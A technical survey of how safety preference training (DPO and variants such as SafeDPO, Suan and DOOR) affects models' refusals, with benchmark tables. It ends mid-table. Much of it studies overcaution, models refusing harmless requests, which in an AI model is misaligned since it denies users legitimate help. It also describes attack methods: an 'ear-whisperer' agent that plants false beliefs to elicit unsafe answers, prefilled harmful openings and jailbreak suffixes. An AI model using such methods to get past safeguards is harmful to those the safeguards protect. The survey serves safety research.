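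The same model did as well as before on multiple-choice tests, but its written answers shared much less wording with the reference answers. The researchers suspect that refusals were the reason. The large models' higher learning rate can't fully explain the increase, because Qwen 2.5 72B had the same settings and stayed stable.

The researchers then trained two of the models on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. With 50,000, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the standard OR-Bench prompts and 70% of the hard ones. Qwen 2.5 72B remained stable even with 100,000. To reach these sizes, the researchers added random, unlabelled examples from three other datasets and put the requests into Egida's jailbreak templates. Some of the added requests may have been harmless, and if their chosen responses were refusals, the training directly taught the models to refuse harmless requests.

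The larger runs therefore don't show that quantity alone causes over-refusal. Training on *DOG-DPO*'s 30,000 selected pairs, for example, raised XSTest refusals only slightly. The starting model also seems to matter in other kinds of training. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) describes a method that trains models to unlearn harmful answers. After this training, one older model refused 7.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and another refused 29.6%.

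The Egida figures may also be too high, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for set phrases. Their list includes "I don't" and "harm reduction", which can easily appear in a helpful answer about medicines or drugs. They acknowledge that a model could begin with "I'm sorry", then answer the question, and still be counted as refusing. Training on Egida's cautious chosen responses could make such phrases more common even in helpful answers.

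### AIDSAFE and the misleading agent

Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, found a much larger increase when the rejected responses were not clearly harmful. Their method, AIDSAFE, produces training data for models that reason about safety rules before they answer. Two agents running the same language model discuss a request in light of five written policies and correct each other for up to three rounds. Another agent then removes repetitive or deceptive reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the results, mixed with an equal amount of general data.

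Next, to make preference pairs for DPO, they began with the usual method of sampling several responses from the fine-tuned model to each of 3,000 new prompts. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier, ranked the responses, and the safest and least safe became the chosen and rejected ones. But the model already followed the policies closely, even in its worst responses. When another model graded how well the reasoning followed the policies, the chosen and rejected responses received nearly the same average score.

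To get worse responses, the researchers added an agent they call the "ear-whisperer". It writes a short false belief, which they put in front of the request to mislead the model. They developed these beliefs in four steps:

1. One agent writes harmful requests, and the ear-whisperer writes beliefs to go with them, starting from a few bad examples.
2. The target model answers each request with and without the belief.
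3. ShieldGemma scores both answers for harm. The difference determines which beliefs and requests the two agents see as examples in the next round.
4. After 100 rounds, the researchers use the most effective beliefs to obtain the rejected responses. They sample the chosen responses without any belief.

The rejected response therefore contains flawed reasoning as well as an unsafe answer. The target model still generates it. Kumarage and colleagues warn that the technique works less well on models with strong safety training, which are harder to mislead.

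The table shows the effect of DPO on these pairs. The first three rows give the share of safe responses:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, harmful prompts like those in training | 96.00% | 97.04% |
| WildChat, unsafe prompts from real users | 85.95% | 94.22% |
| StrongREJECT, with 12 kinds of jailbreak | 94.04% | 94.91% |
| XSTest, safe prompts answered | 91.84% | 80.67% |
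| MMLU, general knowledge | 34.51% | 33.07% |

The model became clearly safer on WildChat but only about one percentage point safer on the other two tests, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose from about 8% to 19%. Training on pairs from ordinary sampling raised safety to 100% but caused far more refusals, with the share of XSTest prompts answered falling to as low as 51.82%.

Kumarage and colleagues attribute this to overfitting but don't test the cause. A plausible cause is that when both responses are safe, the classifier still has to rank one lower, and that will often be the one that says more about the sensitive subject. DPO then teaches the model to avoid the subject. A rejected response that breaks the policies would instead teach it to avoid violations.

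Razin and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models began to refuse less when most of their pairs contained two refusals. The general-purpose reward model they used to choose between the refusals may have given the more forthcoming one a higher score. If so, how the reward model ranks two safe responses could determine whether the pair makes the trained model more or less evasive.

The comparison within AIDSAFE favours clearly harmful rejected responses, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the chosen responses also changed from the highest-ranked of several samples to a direct sample. The paper also gives only the worst XSTest result for ordinary sampling, so the typical gap may be smaller.

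### Why refusals spread

Training without rejected responses can also make models over-refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* repeats an earlier supervised fine-tuning method that adds refusals of harmful prompts to ordinary instruction data. After this training, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts that seemed toxic rose above 20%. The tendency to refuse appeared early in training.

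One proposed cause is that the chosen responses are too alike. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined a sample of the refusal data from the 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues and found that most refusals opened with a refusal statement and then gave a reason. If nearly all the responses a model learns to imitate begin this way, it can lower its loss by becoming more likely to open with a refusal to any prompt.

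Such a shift would mainly affect prompts that the model already had some tendency to refuse. If training multiplied the odds of refusal by 20 on every prompt, an ordinary question's chance of being refused would rise from 0.01% to only 0.2%, but the chance for a harmless question that looks suspicious could rise from 2% to 29%. The change would barely affect scores on general benchmarks, but it would show up on XSTest and OR-Bench.

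More elaborate chosen responses don't reliably prevent models from refusing harmless requests. Before their DPO experiment, Kumarage and colleagues compared fine-tuning on AIDSAFE's reasoned answers with fine-tuning on the safe answers already in the datasets. Mistral answered 98.80% of XSTest prompts before fine-tuning, 91.84% after training on the reasoned answers, and 87.60% after training on the existing ones. Qwen 2.5 7B, however, lost more with the reasoned answers, falling from 99.20% to 93.60%, than with the existing ones, which lowered it to 98.00%.

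Another proposed cause is a lack of harmless prompts in the training data. If every prompt is harmful and every chosen response is cautious, a model can reach a low loss by refusing everything. Egida's main training sets were like this. Its researchers also tried mixing in ordinary preference data, but they reported only attack success rates for those runs, so they didn't show whether the added data reduced over-refusal.

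Training on ordinary harmless prompts may not be enough to prevent this. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* repeated fine-tuning that included plenty of them, and the models still refused too many harmless requests. The model needs to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, and general instructions contain few of these similar but harmless requests.

### When harmful and harmless prompts share a gradient

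Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer a more precise account of how refusal spreads to these harmless lookalikes. They study supervised training, in which the model imitates refusals of harmful prompts. For a lookalike prompt $x'$, they measure how much the model prefers refusing to helping:

$$r(x') = \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x') - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{help}} \mid x')$$

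Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the loss on harmful prompts, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. Let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ be the gradients that would teach the model to refuse or answer the lookalike. A small training step on the harmful prompts then changes the preference by approximately:

$$\Delta r \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; \bar g \rangle$$

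Training a model to refuse harmful prompts can also make it more likely to refuse a harmless prompt that resembles them. This happens if the training changes the model's parameters in a way that is closer to the change needed to refuse the harmless prompt than to the change needed to answer it.

Chen and colleagues' proposition gives a condition that guarantees this. They found that the gradients for harmful prompts are very similar, so a few directions contain most of their combined strength. They split the product above into the part along those directions and the part outside them. If the first part is positive and larger than the absolute value of the second, a small enough step must increase the preference for refusing. This result holds for any model, so the explanation depends on how often real prompts meet the condition.

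The researchers checked this with 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless lookalikes, none of them used in training. They tested three older models (Gemma 7B and two sizes of Llama 2) after each of five passes through the data. The condition held for 70% to 84% of the lookalikes. But when they took a step along the harmful gradient, the predicted and observed changes had a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.37. The theory therefore predicts the general direction of the effect better than it predicts which prompts will be most affected.

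Other training examples can outweigh this pull towards refusal. The full training set also contained 200 ordinary harmless prompts and 100 lookalikes with helpful answers. After standard fine-tuning on this mixture, Llama 2 7B answered 66% of hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 26%. Chen and colleagues say shared gradients may not be the only cause of over-refusal.

The model's internal representations may also contribute. In two-dimensional plots of Llama 2 7B's internal activity, harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes were distinct at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in later layers. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) casts doubt on the stronger claim that the model loses the distinction. Simple classifiers trained on models' internal activity perfectly separated wrongly refused harmless prompts from correctly refused harmful ones, from the early layers onward. A two-dimensional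 plot can show overlap even when the distinction remains, because it leaves out nearly all of the model's internal dimensions. The model may still represent the difference and refuse anyway.

### Is the harmful answer or the refusal responsible?

Chen and colleagues' account has no rejected responses, but the same calculation can include them. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients that would teach the model to imitate the chosen and rejected responses to a harmful prompt. A small DPO step changes the preference for refusing a lookalike by approximately:

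$$\Delta r \approx c\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; g_w \rangle + c\,\langle g_{\text{help}} - g_{\text{refuse}},\; g_l \rangle$$

The factor $c$ combines the learning rate with the pair's weight in the DPO gradient. The first term comes from the chosen refusal and has the same form as in supervised training. The second term comes from the rejected response, and is positive if that response's gradient is more similar to that of a helpful answer to the lookalike than to that of a refusal. This is probably true of a harmful answer, because it also complies with the request and may use similar vocabulary. Making the harmful answer less likely could therefore make helpful answers less likely too.

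By the same reasoning, a safe answer that discusses the subject would make a worse rejected response, because it is even closer to the answer a harmless user should get. This fits the results for AIDSAFE's ordinarily sampled pairs and Kim and Lee's finding that adding plainly toxic replies made their model less evasive than ordinary DPO did. But nobody has measured the second term, and the formula covers only one small step.

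To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare DPO with imitation of the same chosen responses. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, come closest. They translated 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF into Hausa, a West African language, and people corrected 3,000 of them. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on the chosen responses, then ran DPO with the rejected responses included. The helpfulness and language scores in the table run from 0 to 1:

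| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| Imitation, 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| Imitation, all 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that imitation taught the model how to refuse fluently and DPO taught it when to refuse. But on these measures, both DPO models are very close to the model with no training. DPO may instead have undone the fine-tuning, including the improvement in Hausa. A model that writes garbled text can have a low refusal rate without being useful.

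The study also can't show whether DPO kept the model safe, because all five versions counted as refusing every harmful prompt. The untrained model counted as refusing mostly because its Hausa was poor. The 200 harmless test prompts came from a general dataset and weren't chosen to resemble harmful ones, so they don't test the kind of over-refusal that XSTest measures.

A better experiment would start several copies of a model from the same point and give them the same harmful prompts and chosen refusals. One copy would only imitate the refusals. The others would use DPO, each with a different kind of rejected response: harmful answers, safe answers that discuss the subject, or poor but harmless text. Stronger training tends to increase both safety and over-refusal, so researchers should save each copy at several stages and compare how often the copies refuse harmless prompts when their attack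 success rates are the same.

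## What keeps refusals of harmless requests down?

Developers can reduce over-refusal by changing the training data or the loss. The most direct change to the data is to add mirrored pairs, which reverse ordinary safety pairs. In a mirrored pair, the prompt looks harmful but is harmless, the chosen response is a helpful answer, and the rejected response is a refusal. POROver, a 2024 method, used such pairs to correct models that were already safe but refused too much. A stronger model wrote the helpful answers. Pan and colleagues later trained on ordinary and mirrored pairs in equal numbers, and AdvGame produces both kinds during training.

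The gradient calculation used earlier to explain over-refusal also shows what a mirrored pair does. Let $d$ be the gradient that would teach the model to refuse a prompt minus the gradient that would teach it to comply. A small DPO step on a mirrored pair changes $r$, the preference for refusing, on the harmless prompt and on a similar harmful one by approximately:

$$\Delta r_{\text{harmless}} \approx -c\,\lVert d_{\text{harmless}}\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta r_{\text{harmful}} \approx -c\,\langle d_{\text{harmless}},\, d_{\text{harmful}}\rangle$$

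The first change is never positive, so the model becomes less likely to refuse the harmless prompt. But if the two vectors point in similar directions, it also becomes less likely to refuse the harmful one. An ordinary safety pair has the opposite effect on both prompts. Suppose each vector has length 1 and their dot product is 0.9. Training on both pairs then moves each preference in the right direction by only $0.1c$, a tenth of what either pair would achieve alone, because the effects of what the two prompts have in common cancel out.

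### Training on both sides of the line

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured the drawbacks of adding harmless lookalikes. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same subjects. Instead of using preference pairs, they trained the model to imitate its own refusals of harmful prompts and added a second loss term that penalised it for departing from its original behaviour on harmless prompts. That term works because the original model refused only 2% of XSTest's safe prompts. It would not fix a model that already refused too much, but training on mirrored pairs could.

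Training on refusals alone made the model refuse 84.75% of the harmful political prompts, up from 9.47%, and cut its average rate of unsafe answers on three general benchmarks from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts.

The researchers then generated pairs of prompts that share a subject but differ in purpose. One pair is a factual question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy and a request to argue that the agency enforced the policy maliciously. Many people would consider the second request ordinary political argument, and López-Ávila and colleagues accept that where to draw the line is up to whoever deploys the model.

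Adding 4,986 of the harmless prompts to the training data cut refusals of new harmless prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of their harmful counterparts also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%, so the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse rose by about half, from 8.1% to 12.3%. The test had 1,539 prompts of each kind, so the model refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts and about 64 fewer harmful ones.

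The benefit was also local. The next table comes from longer runs that already included 5,000 general harmless examples. The second model, R1-Distill, is a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Model and data | Harmless political prompts refused | Harmful political prompts refused | XSTest safe prompts refused | Unsafe answers, general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general harmless data | 53.0% | 90.6% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
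| The same, with political lookalikes | 4.6% | 87.8% | 13.2% | 18.2% |
| R1-Distill, general harmless data | 82.0% | 85.3% | 18.0% | 45.5% |
| The same, with political lookalikes | 28.7% | 81.0% | 19.2% | 44.0% |

The political lookalikes hardly changed the results on XSTest or the general benchmarks. Qwen's lower XSTest refusal rate also came with a large loss of general safety, since 18% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 0.14% when it was trained on refusals alone. The harmless examples may not explain the whole loss, because the two runs also differed in length and in how the researchers completed the refusal data. Training on a narrow topic may also be a poor way to achieve general safety. ThinkSafe, the earlier method that the researchers adapted, trains on general harmful prompts. Its published results average 5.6% unsafe answers on the same three benchmarks, with only 1.2%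 of XSTest's safe prompts refused.

Another dataset in the study, FakeHarm, contains 11,955 harmless prompts that use alarming words in contexts such as idioms, fiction and questions about history. Training on it sharply reduced refusals on XSTest. López-Ávila and colleagues write in their results that unsafe answers also fell, but in a figure caption they write that unsafe answers rose from near zero. The caption is more plausible, because training on refusals alone had left almost no unsafe answers to remove.

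The source of the harmless answers also affected refusals. In one comparison, replacing another model's answers with verified answers from Qwen itself lowered XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2% and modestly increased unsafe answers. Chance could account for much of that drop, because runs that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 8 percentage points on XSTest. In a second comparison, the drop was larger, from 25.2% to 4.4%.

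### Safe alternatives to a flat refusal

Developers can also use chosen responses to harmful prompts that explain the danger and offer safe, related help instead of flatly refusing. Someone who asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi might learn why this is illegal and how to set up their own connection. Such an answer is closer than a flat refusal to a helpful reply to a similar but harmless prompt, so by the gradient calculation, making it more likely should push the model less towards refusing. It also keeps the chosen responses from all opening with the same few words.

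*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* took the chosen responses for its Egida dataset from two models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small. Even with no jailbreak, Mistral answered 21% of the dataset's requests unsafely, compared with 1% for Phi. The paper still gave priority to Mistral's safe answers because they were fuller and better written. This took extra work, because the researchers had to remove the unsafe answers using Llama Guard and their own review.

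Fuller answers did not stop Llama 3.1 70B from over-refusing after training on Egida. The paper has no version trained only on short refusals, so over-refusal might have been worse without the fuller answers. AdvGame's judge gives flat refusals lower scores, yet its Llama model also became much more likely to refuse disguised harmless requests. A longer answer also has more room for a harmful detail that the judge misses. The main argument for safe alternatives is therefore their value to the user, since their effect on over-refusal is uncertain.

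### The advice against mixing in harmless data

The Egida researchers mixed Egida with Infinity-Preference, a general preference dataset, which made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the mixture. Harmful examples alone gave the best resistance to attack, both at the same total number of examples and at the same number of harmful ones. The researchers advise against mixing safe data with harmful examples, but they did not test mirrored pairs, so their results don't rule those out.

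The comparison at equal numbers of harmful examples is more informative because it rules out less safety data in the mixtures as the explanation. Ordinary preference data itself seems to have weakened the protection. But general preference pairs contain few harmless requests that look harmful, and they don't use wrongful refusals as rejected responses.

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* doesn't report over-refusal rates for these mixtures, although, according to its introduction, the two kinds of data were combined to balance refusals with proper answers. After training with mirrored pairs, Pan and colleagues' model resisted PAIR and still answered nearly all the harmless lookalikes. A fair test of the advice would add mirrored pairs to Egida and report both attack success and over-refusal rates.

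### SafeDPO

Some methods leave the prompts alone and change how the loss treats each pair. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, address a problem with general preference labels, which is that people sometimes prefer a harmful answer because it is more helpful. Their method needs a label for each response that marks it as safe or unsafe, and it applies three rules before training:

- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair.
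- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both responses are unsafe, drop the pair.

The last rule removes pairs that reward one harmful answer over another, which can make a model less likely to refuse. The loss then adds a safety margin, $\Delta$, to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\big(\beta m - (h_l - h_w)\,\Delta\big)$$

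Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the relabelled dataset, $m$ is the usual DPO margin, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The chosen response is now always safe, so $\Delta$ applies only to pairs whose rejected response is unsafe. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\Delta$ at 5, these pairs start with a gradient weight of 0.993 instead of 0.5, and the weight stays above 0.5 until the margin reaches 50 nats. The loss therefore keeps pushing down the probability of already unlikely harmful responses for much longer than standard DPO does.

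Kim and colleagues derive the method from the goal of finding the most helpful model that gives unsafe responses zero probability. They prove that $\Delta$ does not change the best solution, because the margin between a safe and an unsafe response is infinite there and subtracting a fixed number like $\Delta$ makes no difference. Real training stops well short of this point, so $\Delta$ can matter in practice. In their experiments, $\Delta$ values from 0 to 20 all gave high safety, but a value of 50 made the model less helpful.

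They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge:

| Training | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly | Unsafe prompts answered harmlessly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| SafeRLHF, a reinforcement learning method | 3.2% | 84.5% |
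| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Dropping the pairs in which people had preferred an unsafe response helped only a little. SafeDPO kept many of those pairs but swapped them, so that the harmful response became the rejected one. It was already very safe on the PKU-SafeRLHF test with $\Delta$ at zero, so the swapping probably explains most of its advantage over filtering. This is good evidence that harmful rejected responses add something that filtering alone does not. But SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 10 for DPO on harmlessness labels.

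Human evaluation of SafeDPO found a drop in helpfulness that GPT-4's scores did not show. GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful of the methods, but five human annotators gave it a helpfulness score of 0.499, compared with 0.868 for the model before preference training. Part of that drop is desirable, because the test included harmful questions that the earlier model had often answered.

### Suan

Cherednichenko and Klypa took a different approach with Suan, published in September 2026. They first decided how each pair should change the model, then found a loss with that gradient. For one pair, the loss is:

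$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\log\cosh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\rho(y)\right)$$

The first term compares the two responses' current probabilities, whereas DPO compares how much they have changed since training began. DPO therefore starts every pair at a weight of 0.5, even if the model already strongly prefers the safe response. With $\tau$ at 1, as in the paper, Suan gives a weight of 0.27 to a pair whose responses are equally likely, and about 0.004 to one whose safe response is 100 times more likely. The number $\tau$ makes training on a pair fade sooner, which is the opposite of what SafeDPO's $\Delta$ does.

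The second term pulls both responses towards their probabilities in the reference model. Its gradient multiplies each response's own gradient by $\beta(\sigma(\log\rho(y)) - \tfrac{1}{2})$, which never exceeds $\beta/2$ in size, so the pull cannot overwhelm the first term. The second term also discourages likelihood displacement, because the loss rises if the chosen response becomes less likely than at the start.

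Together, the two terms give training a stopping point. Suppose the two responses start equally likely and their probabilities can move freely. With $\tau$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the terms balance once the chosen response has become about 3.6 times more likely and the rejected one about 3.6 times less likely. DPO has no such stopping point, so it keeps pushing the two probabilities apart, though ever more weakly.

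Comparing current probabilities could cause a problem when the two responses differ in length, because a long response is usually far less probable than a short one. If the chosen response is a one-line refusal and the rejected one is several paragraphs of instructions, Suan may treat the pair as already learned even though the model would comply. The paper does not examine this problem. DPO divides by the reference model's probabilities, which removes most of the effect.

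Cherednichenko and Klypa tested the losses on eight open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They started from versions with no chat or safety training, fine-tuned them on general instructions, then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows averages over the eight models. Helpfulness is a judge model's score, from 1 to 5, for responses to ordinary requests from AlpacaEval.

| Training | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | XSTest safe prompts refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Helpfulness |
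|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 39.6% | 42.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 5.6% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 1.7% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 22.6% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 11.2% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

DPO and SafeDPO were the safest but refused many harmless requests. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin, refused few but improved safety much less. Suan refused about as few harmless requests as IPO and was considerably safer, though it complied with more than twice as many HarmBench requests as DPO.

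The averages combine models with very different results. On Llama 3.1, IPO did almost as well as Suan, with a HarmBench attack success rate of 9.9% against 8.2%, and IPO refused slightly fewer of the OR-Bench prompts. A developer working only with Llama would have little reason to prefer Suan. On Falcon 3, however, attacks succeeded 33.1% of the time with IPO and 11.5% with Suan.

The comparison also favours Suan in some ways. The researchers chose its settings using XSTest and two other benchmarks that they later used for the comparison, but kept the competing methods at their published defaults. They did not compare the methods at equal attack success rates, so gentler training may explain some of Suan's advantage on harmless requests. They also tested only direct harmful requests and left jailbreaks for future work, so the paper doesn't show whether Suan protects against the attacks that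 safety pairs are often meant to prevent.

DPO's over-refusal rate depends heavily on the setup. The DPO-trained model refused 25.3% of XSTest's safe prompts in Cherednichenko and Klypa's study, but 4% in the harmlessness version tested by Kim and colleagues. Both studies used PKU-SafeRLHF, but their models, judges and training settings differed. Cherednichenko and Klypa also built their pairs from the safe and unsafe labels, while Kim and colleagues used people's judgements of which response was less harmful. Choosing better pairs or settings might therefore reduce over-refusal as much as changing the loss does.

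### When later training removes refusals

Training can unintentionally reduce refusals too far. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach small models to refuse harmful requests. The models had 1 billion parameters and came from an early stage of pretraining. They then ran DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset for general answer quality that does not target safety.

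The researchers compared versions whose last 500 million tokens of pretraining came from different kinds of text, along with one version that skipped this extra pretraining. The table shows how many percentage points of refusal each version lost during DPO:

| Last pretraining text | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest unsafe prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
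| General web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |

The web-text version refused 89.5% of harmful requests before DPO and only about 57% by the end. Refusals fell most on XSTest's unsafe prompts, which differ from harmless ones by a small edit. Training to be helpful should interfere most with refusal on these prompts.

Refusals can also fall after training that doesn't use preference data. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the same two versions to find greatest common divisors, both learned equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text version and 6.1 in the safety-text version. The safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them, protected the model better when it came last. The model lost 50.7 points on XSTest's unsafe prompts when another kind of web text followed the safety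 text, and 34.8 when the order was reversed.

The refusals that remained did not separate harmful requests from harmless ones especially well. The safety-text version also refused more of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' answers were. When a model this small stops refusing a harmful request, its answer is not always harmful, because it may comply and still produce nothing useful.

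Larger or fully pretrained models may retain refusals better. When Lu and colleagues repeated the web-text experiment from a checkpoint with about 80 times as much pretraining, the model still refused 84.7% of XSTest's unsafe prompts after DPO. They also taught refusal only by imitation, so the study doesn't show whether refusals learned from harmful rejected responses would last longer.

The same process may explain why general preference data weakened the protection gained from Egida. In both studies, pairs that rewarded ordinary helpfulness made models comply with more harmful requests, whether they were used after the safety training or alongside it. A developer could try to prevent this by keeping some safety pairs and mirrored pairs in every later stage of training, but neither study tested that.

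## Do other methods make better use of the same harmful examples?

SafeDPO and Suan change how strongly each pair affects the model, but they still contrast a harmful answer with a safe one. Developers can instead train the model to stop partway through the harmful answer, or they can lower that answer's probability without comparing it with another answer.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO suppresses harmful answers more than it teaches refusal. The weight in the DPO gradient shrinks as the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer grows, so once the harmful answer has become much less likely, the model nearly stops learning to refuse, even if refusals are still rare. They also expect DPO to generalise poorly, because likelihood displacement can shift probability to answers outside the pair, which attackers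 have many ways to elicit.

How soon the learning stops depends on $\beta$. Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.5, which makes the weight 0.007 at a margin of 10 nats. The more common value of 0.1 would make it 0.27, so their experiments show a severe form of the problem.

### Safety in the first few tokens

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a model can also make a whole harmful answer improbable by lowering the probability of only its first few tokens. Suppose training cuts the first token's probability from 0.1 to one in a billion and changes nothing else. The margin grows by 18.4 nats, and with $\beta$ at 0.5 the pair's weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.0001. The pair then has almost no further effect on DPO training, but an attacker who supplies the first token still gets the rest of the answer.

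In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training in chat models of the time mainly affected the first few tokens of a response. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". When the researchers compared how the two versions predicted the text of harmful answers, the predictions differed mainly at the first few tokens.

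Attackers can exploit this by writing the start of the model's answer themselves. Llama 2 7B Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given 40. Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 256 "recovery" examples. In half of the training samples, a refusal followed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and in the other half it came straight after the prompt. This reduced the two rates to 2.8% and 4.5%. It also cut the success rate of an optimised-suffix attack on AdvBench requests from 65.6% to 19.0%, with little loss of general answer quality. The new model remained vulnerable to further fine-tuning on harmful examples.

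One explanation for the weakness, from *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), is that the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun, so the later tokens teach the model little. The paper also shows that attackers can insert harmful text further into a response, so protecting the opening isn't enough.

*From Shallow to Deep* (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from safe requests using the model's internal activity before it starts to answer. After a forced opening, the classifier did only slightly better than chance. By then, the model may no longer represent the request's purpose, or may represent it differently. *ShallowDefend* (2026) takes as given that safety training acts early, so it has the model write an explicit assessment and decision before it answers.

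### Refusing and unlearning as separate goals

Zhao and colleagues combine recovery examples with a separate penalty on the harmful answer, in a method called DOOR. For one pair, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,\, y_{l,<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)$$

The first term trains the model to write the refusal $y_w$ after the prompt and a harmful opening $y_{l,<k}$ of random length. Its gradient shrinks only as the refusal becomes more likely, regardless of the harmful answer's probability.

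The second term is negative preference optimization (NPO), which is the DPO loss without the chosen response. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to make models forget training data. The older method, gradient ascent, lowers the probability of unwanted text at full strength throughout training, and the model soon produces gibberish. NPO multiplies the gradient by $2\sigma(\beta\log\rho(y_l))$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. If a full-strength step lowers the log-probability by 1 nat, 1,000 steps of gradient ascent lower it by 1,000 nats, while 1,000 steps of NPO with $\beta$ at 0.5 lower it by about 14.

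A second version, W-DOOR, works token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{W-DOOR}} = -\sum_t v_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x,\, y_{l,<k},\, y_{w,<t}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\sum_t \log\sigma\big(-\beta\log\rho_t\big)$$

$$v_t = \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_{w,t} \mid x,\, y_{l,<k},\, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x,\, y_{l,<k},\, y_{w,<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the change in probability of the harmful answer's token $t$, given the tokens before it. The weight $v_t$ is large for refusal tokens that have a much higher probability under a safer model, $\pi^*$, than under the reference model. With $\tau$ at 5, a token that is 32 times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under the reference model gets a weight of 2. Words such as "cannot" after a harmful opening tend to get high weights. In practice $\pi^*$ is a model trained with DPO, so W-DOOR needs a DPO run first.

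W-DOOR lowered the probability of later harmful tokens more than the other methods. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its token weights, which reduce the influence of refusal words that also occur in harmful text. The separate penalty on each token could also explain it, because later tokens are still penalized after the opening becomes unlikely.

For their experiments, they fine-tuned a copy of each model on 110 harmful examples until it complied with harmful requests. The copy wrote the rejected responses to 400 requests, the original model wrote the refusals, and people checked both. Training also included 400 ordinary instructions. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, in the last column:

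| Training | Forced harmful opening | Optimised suffix | AutoDAN | Multi-turn attack | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 57.7% |
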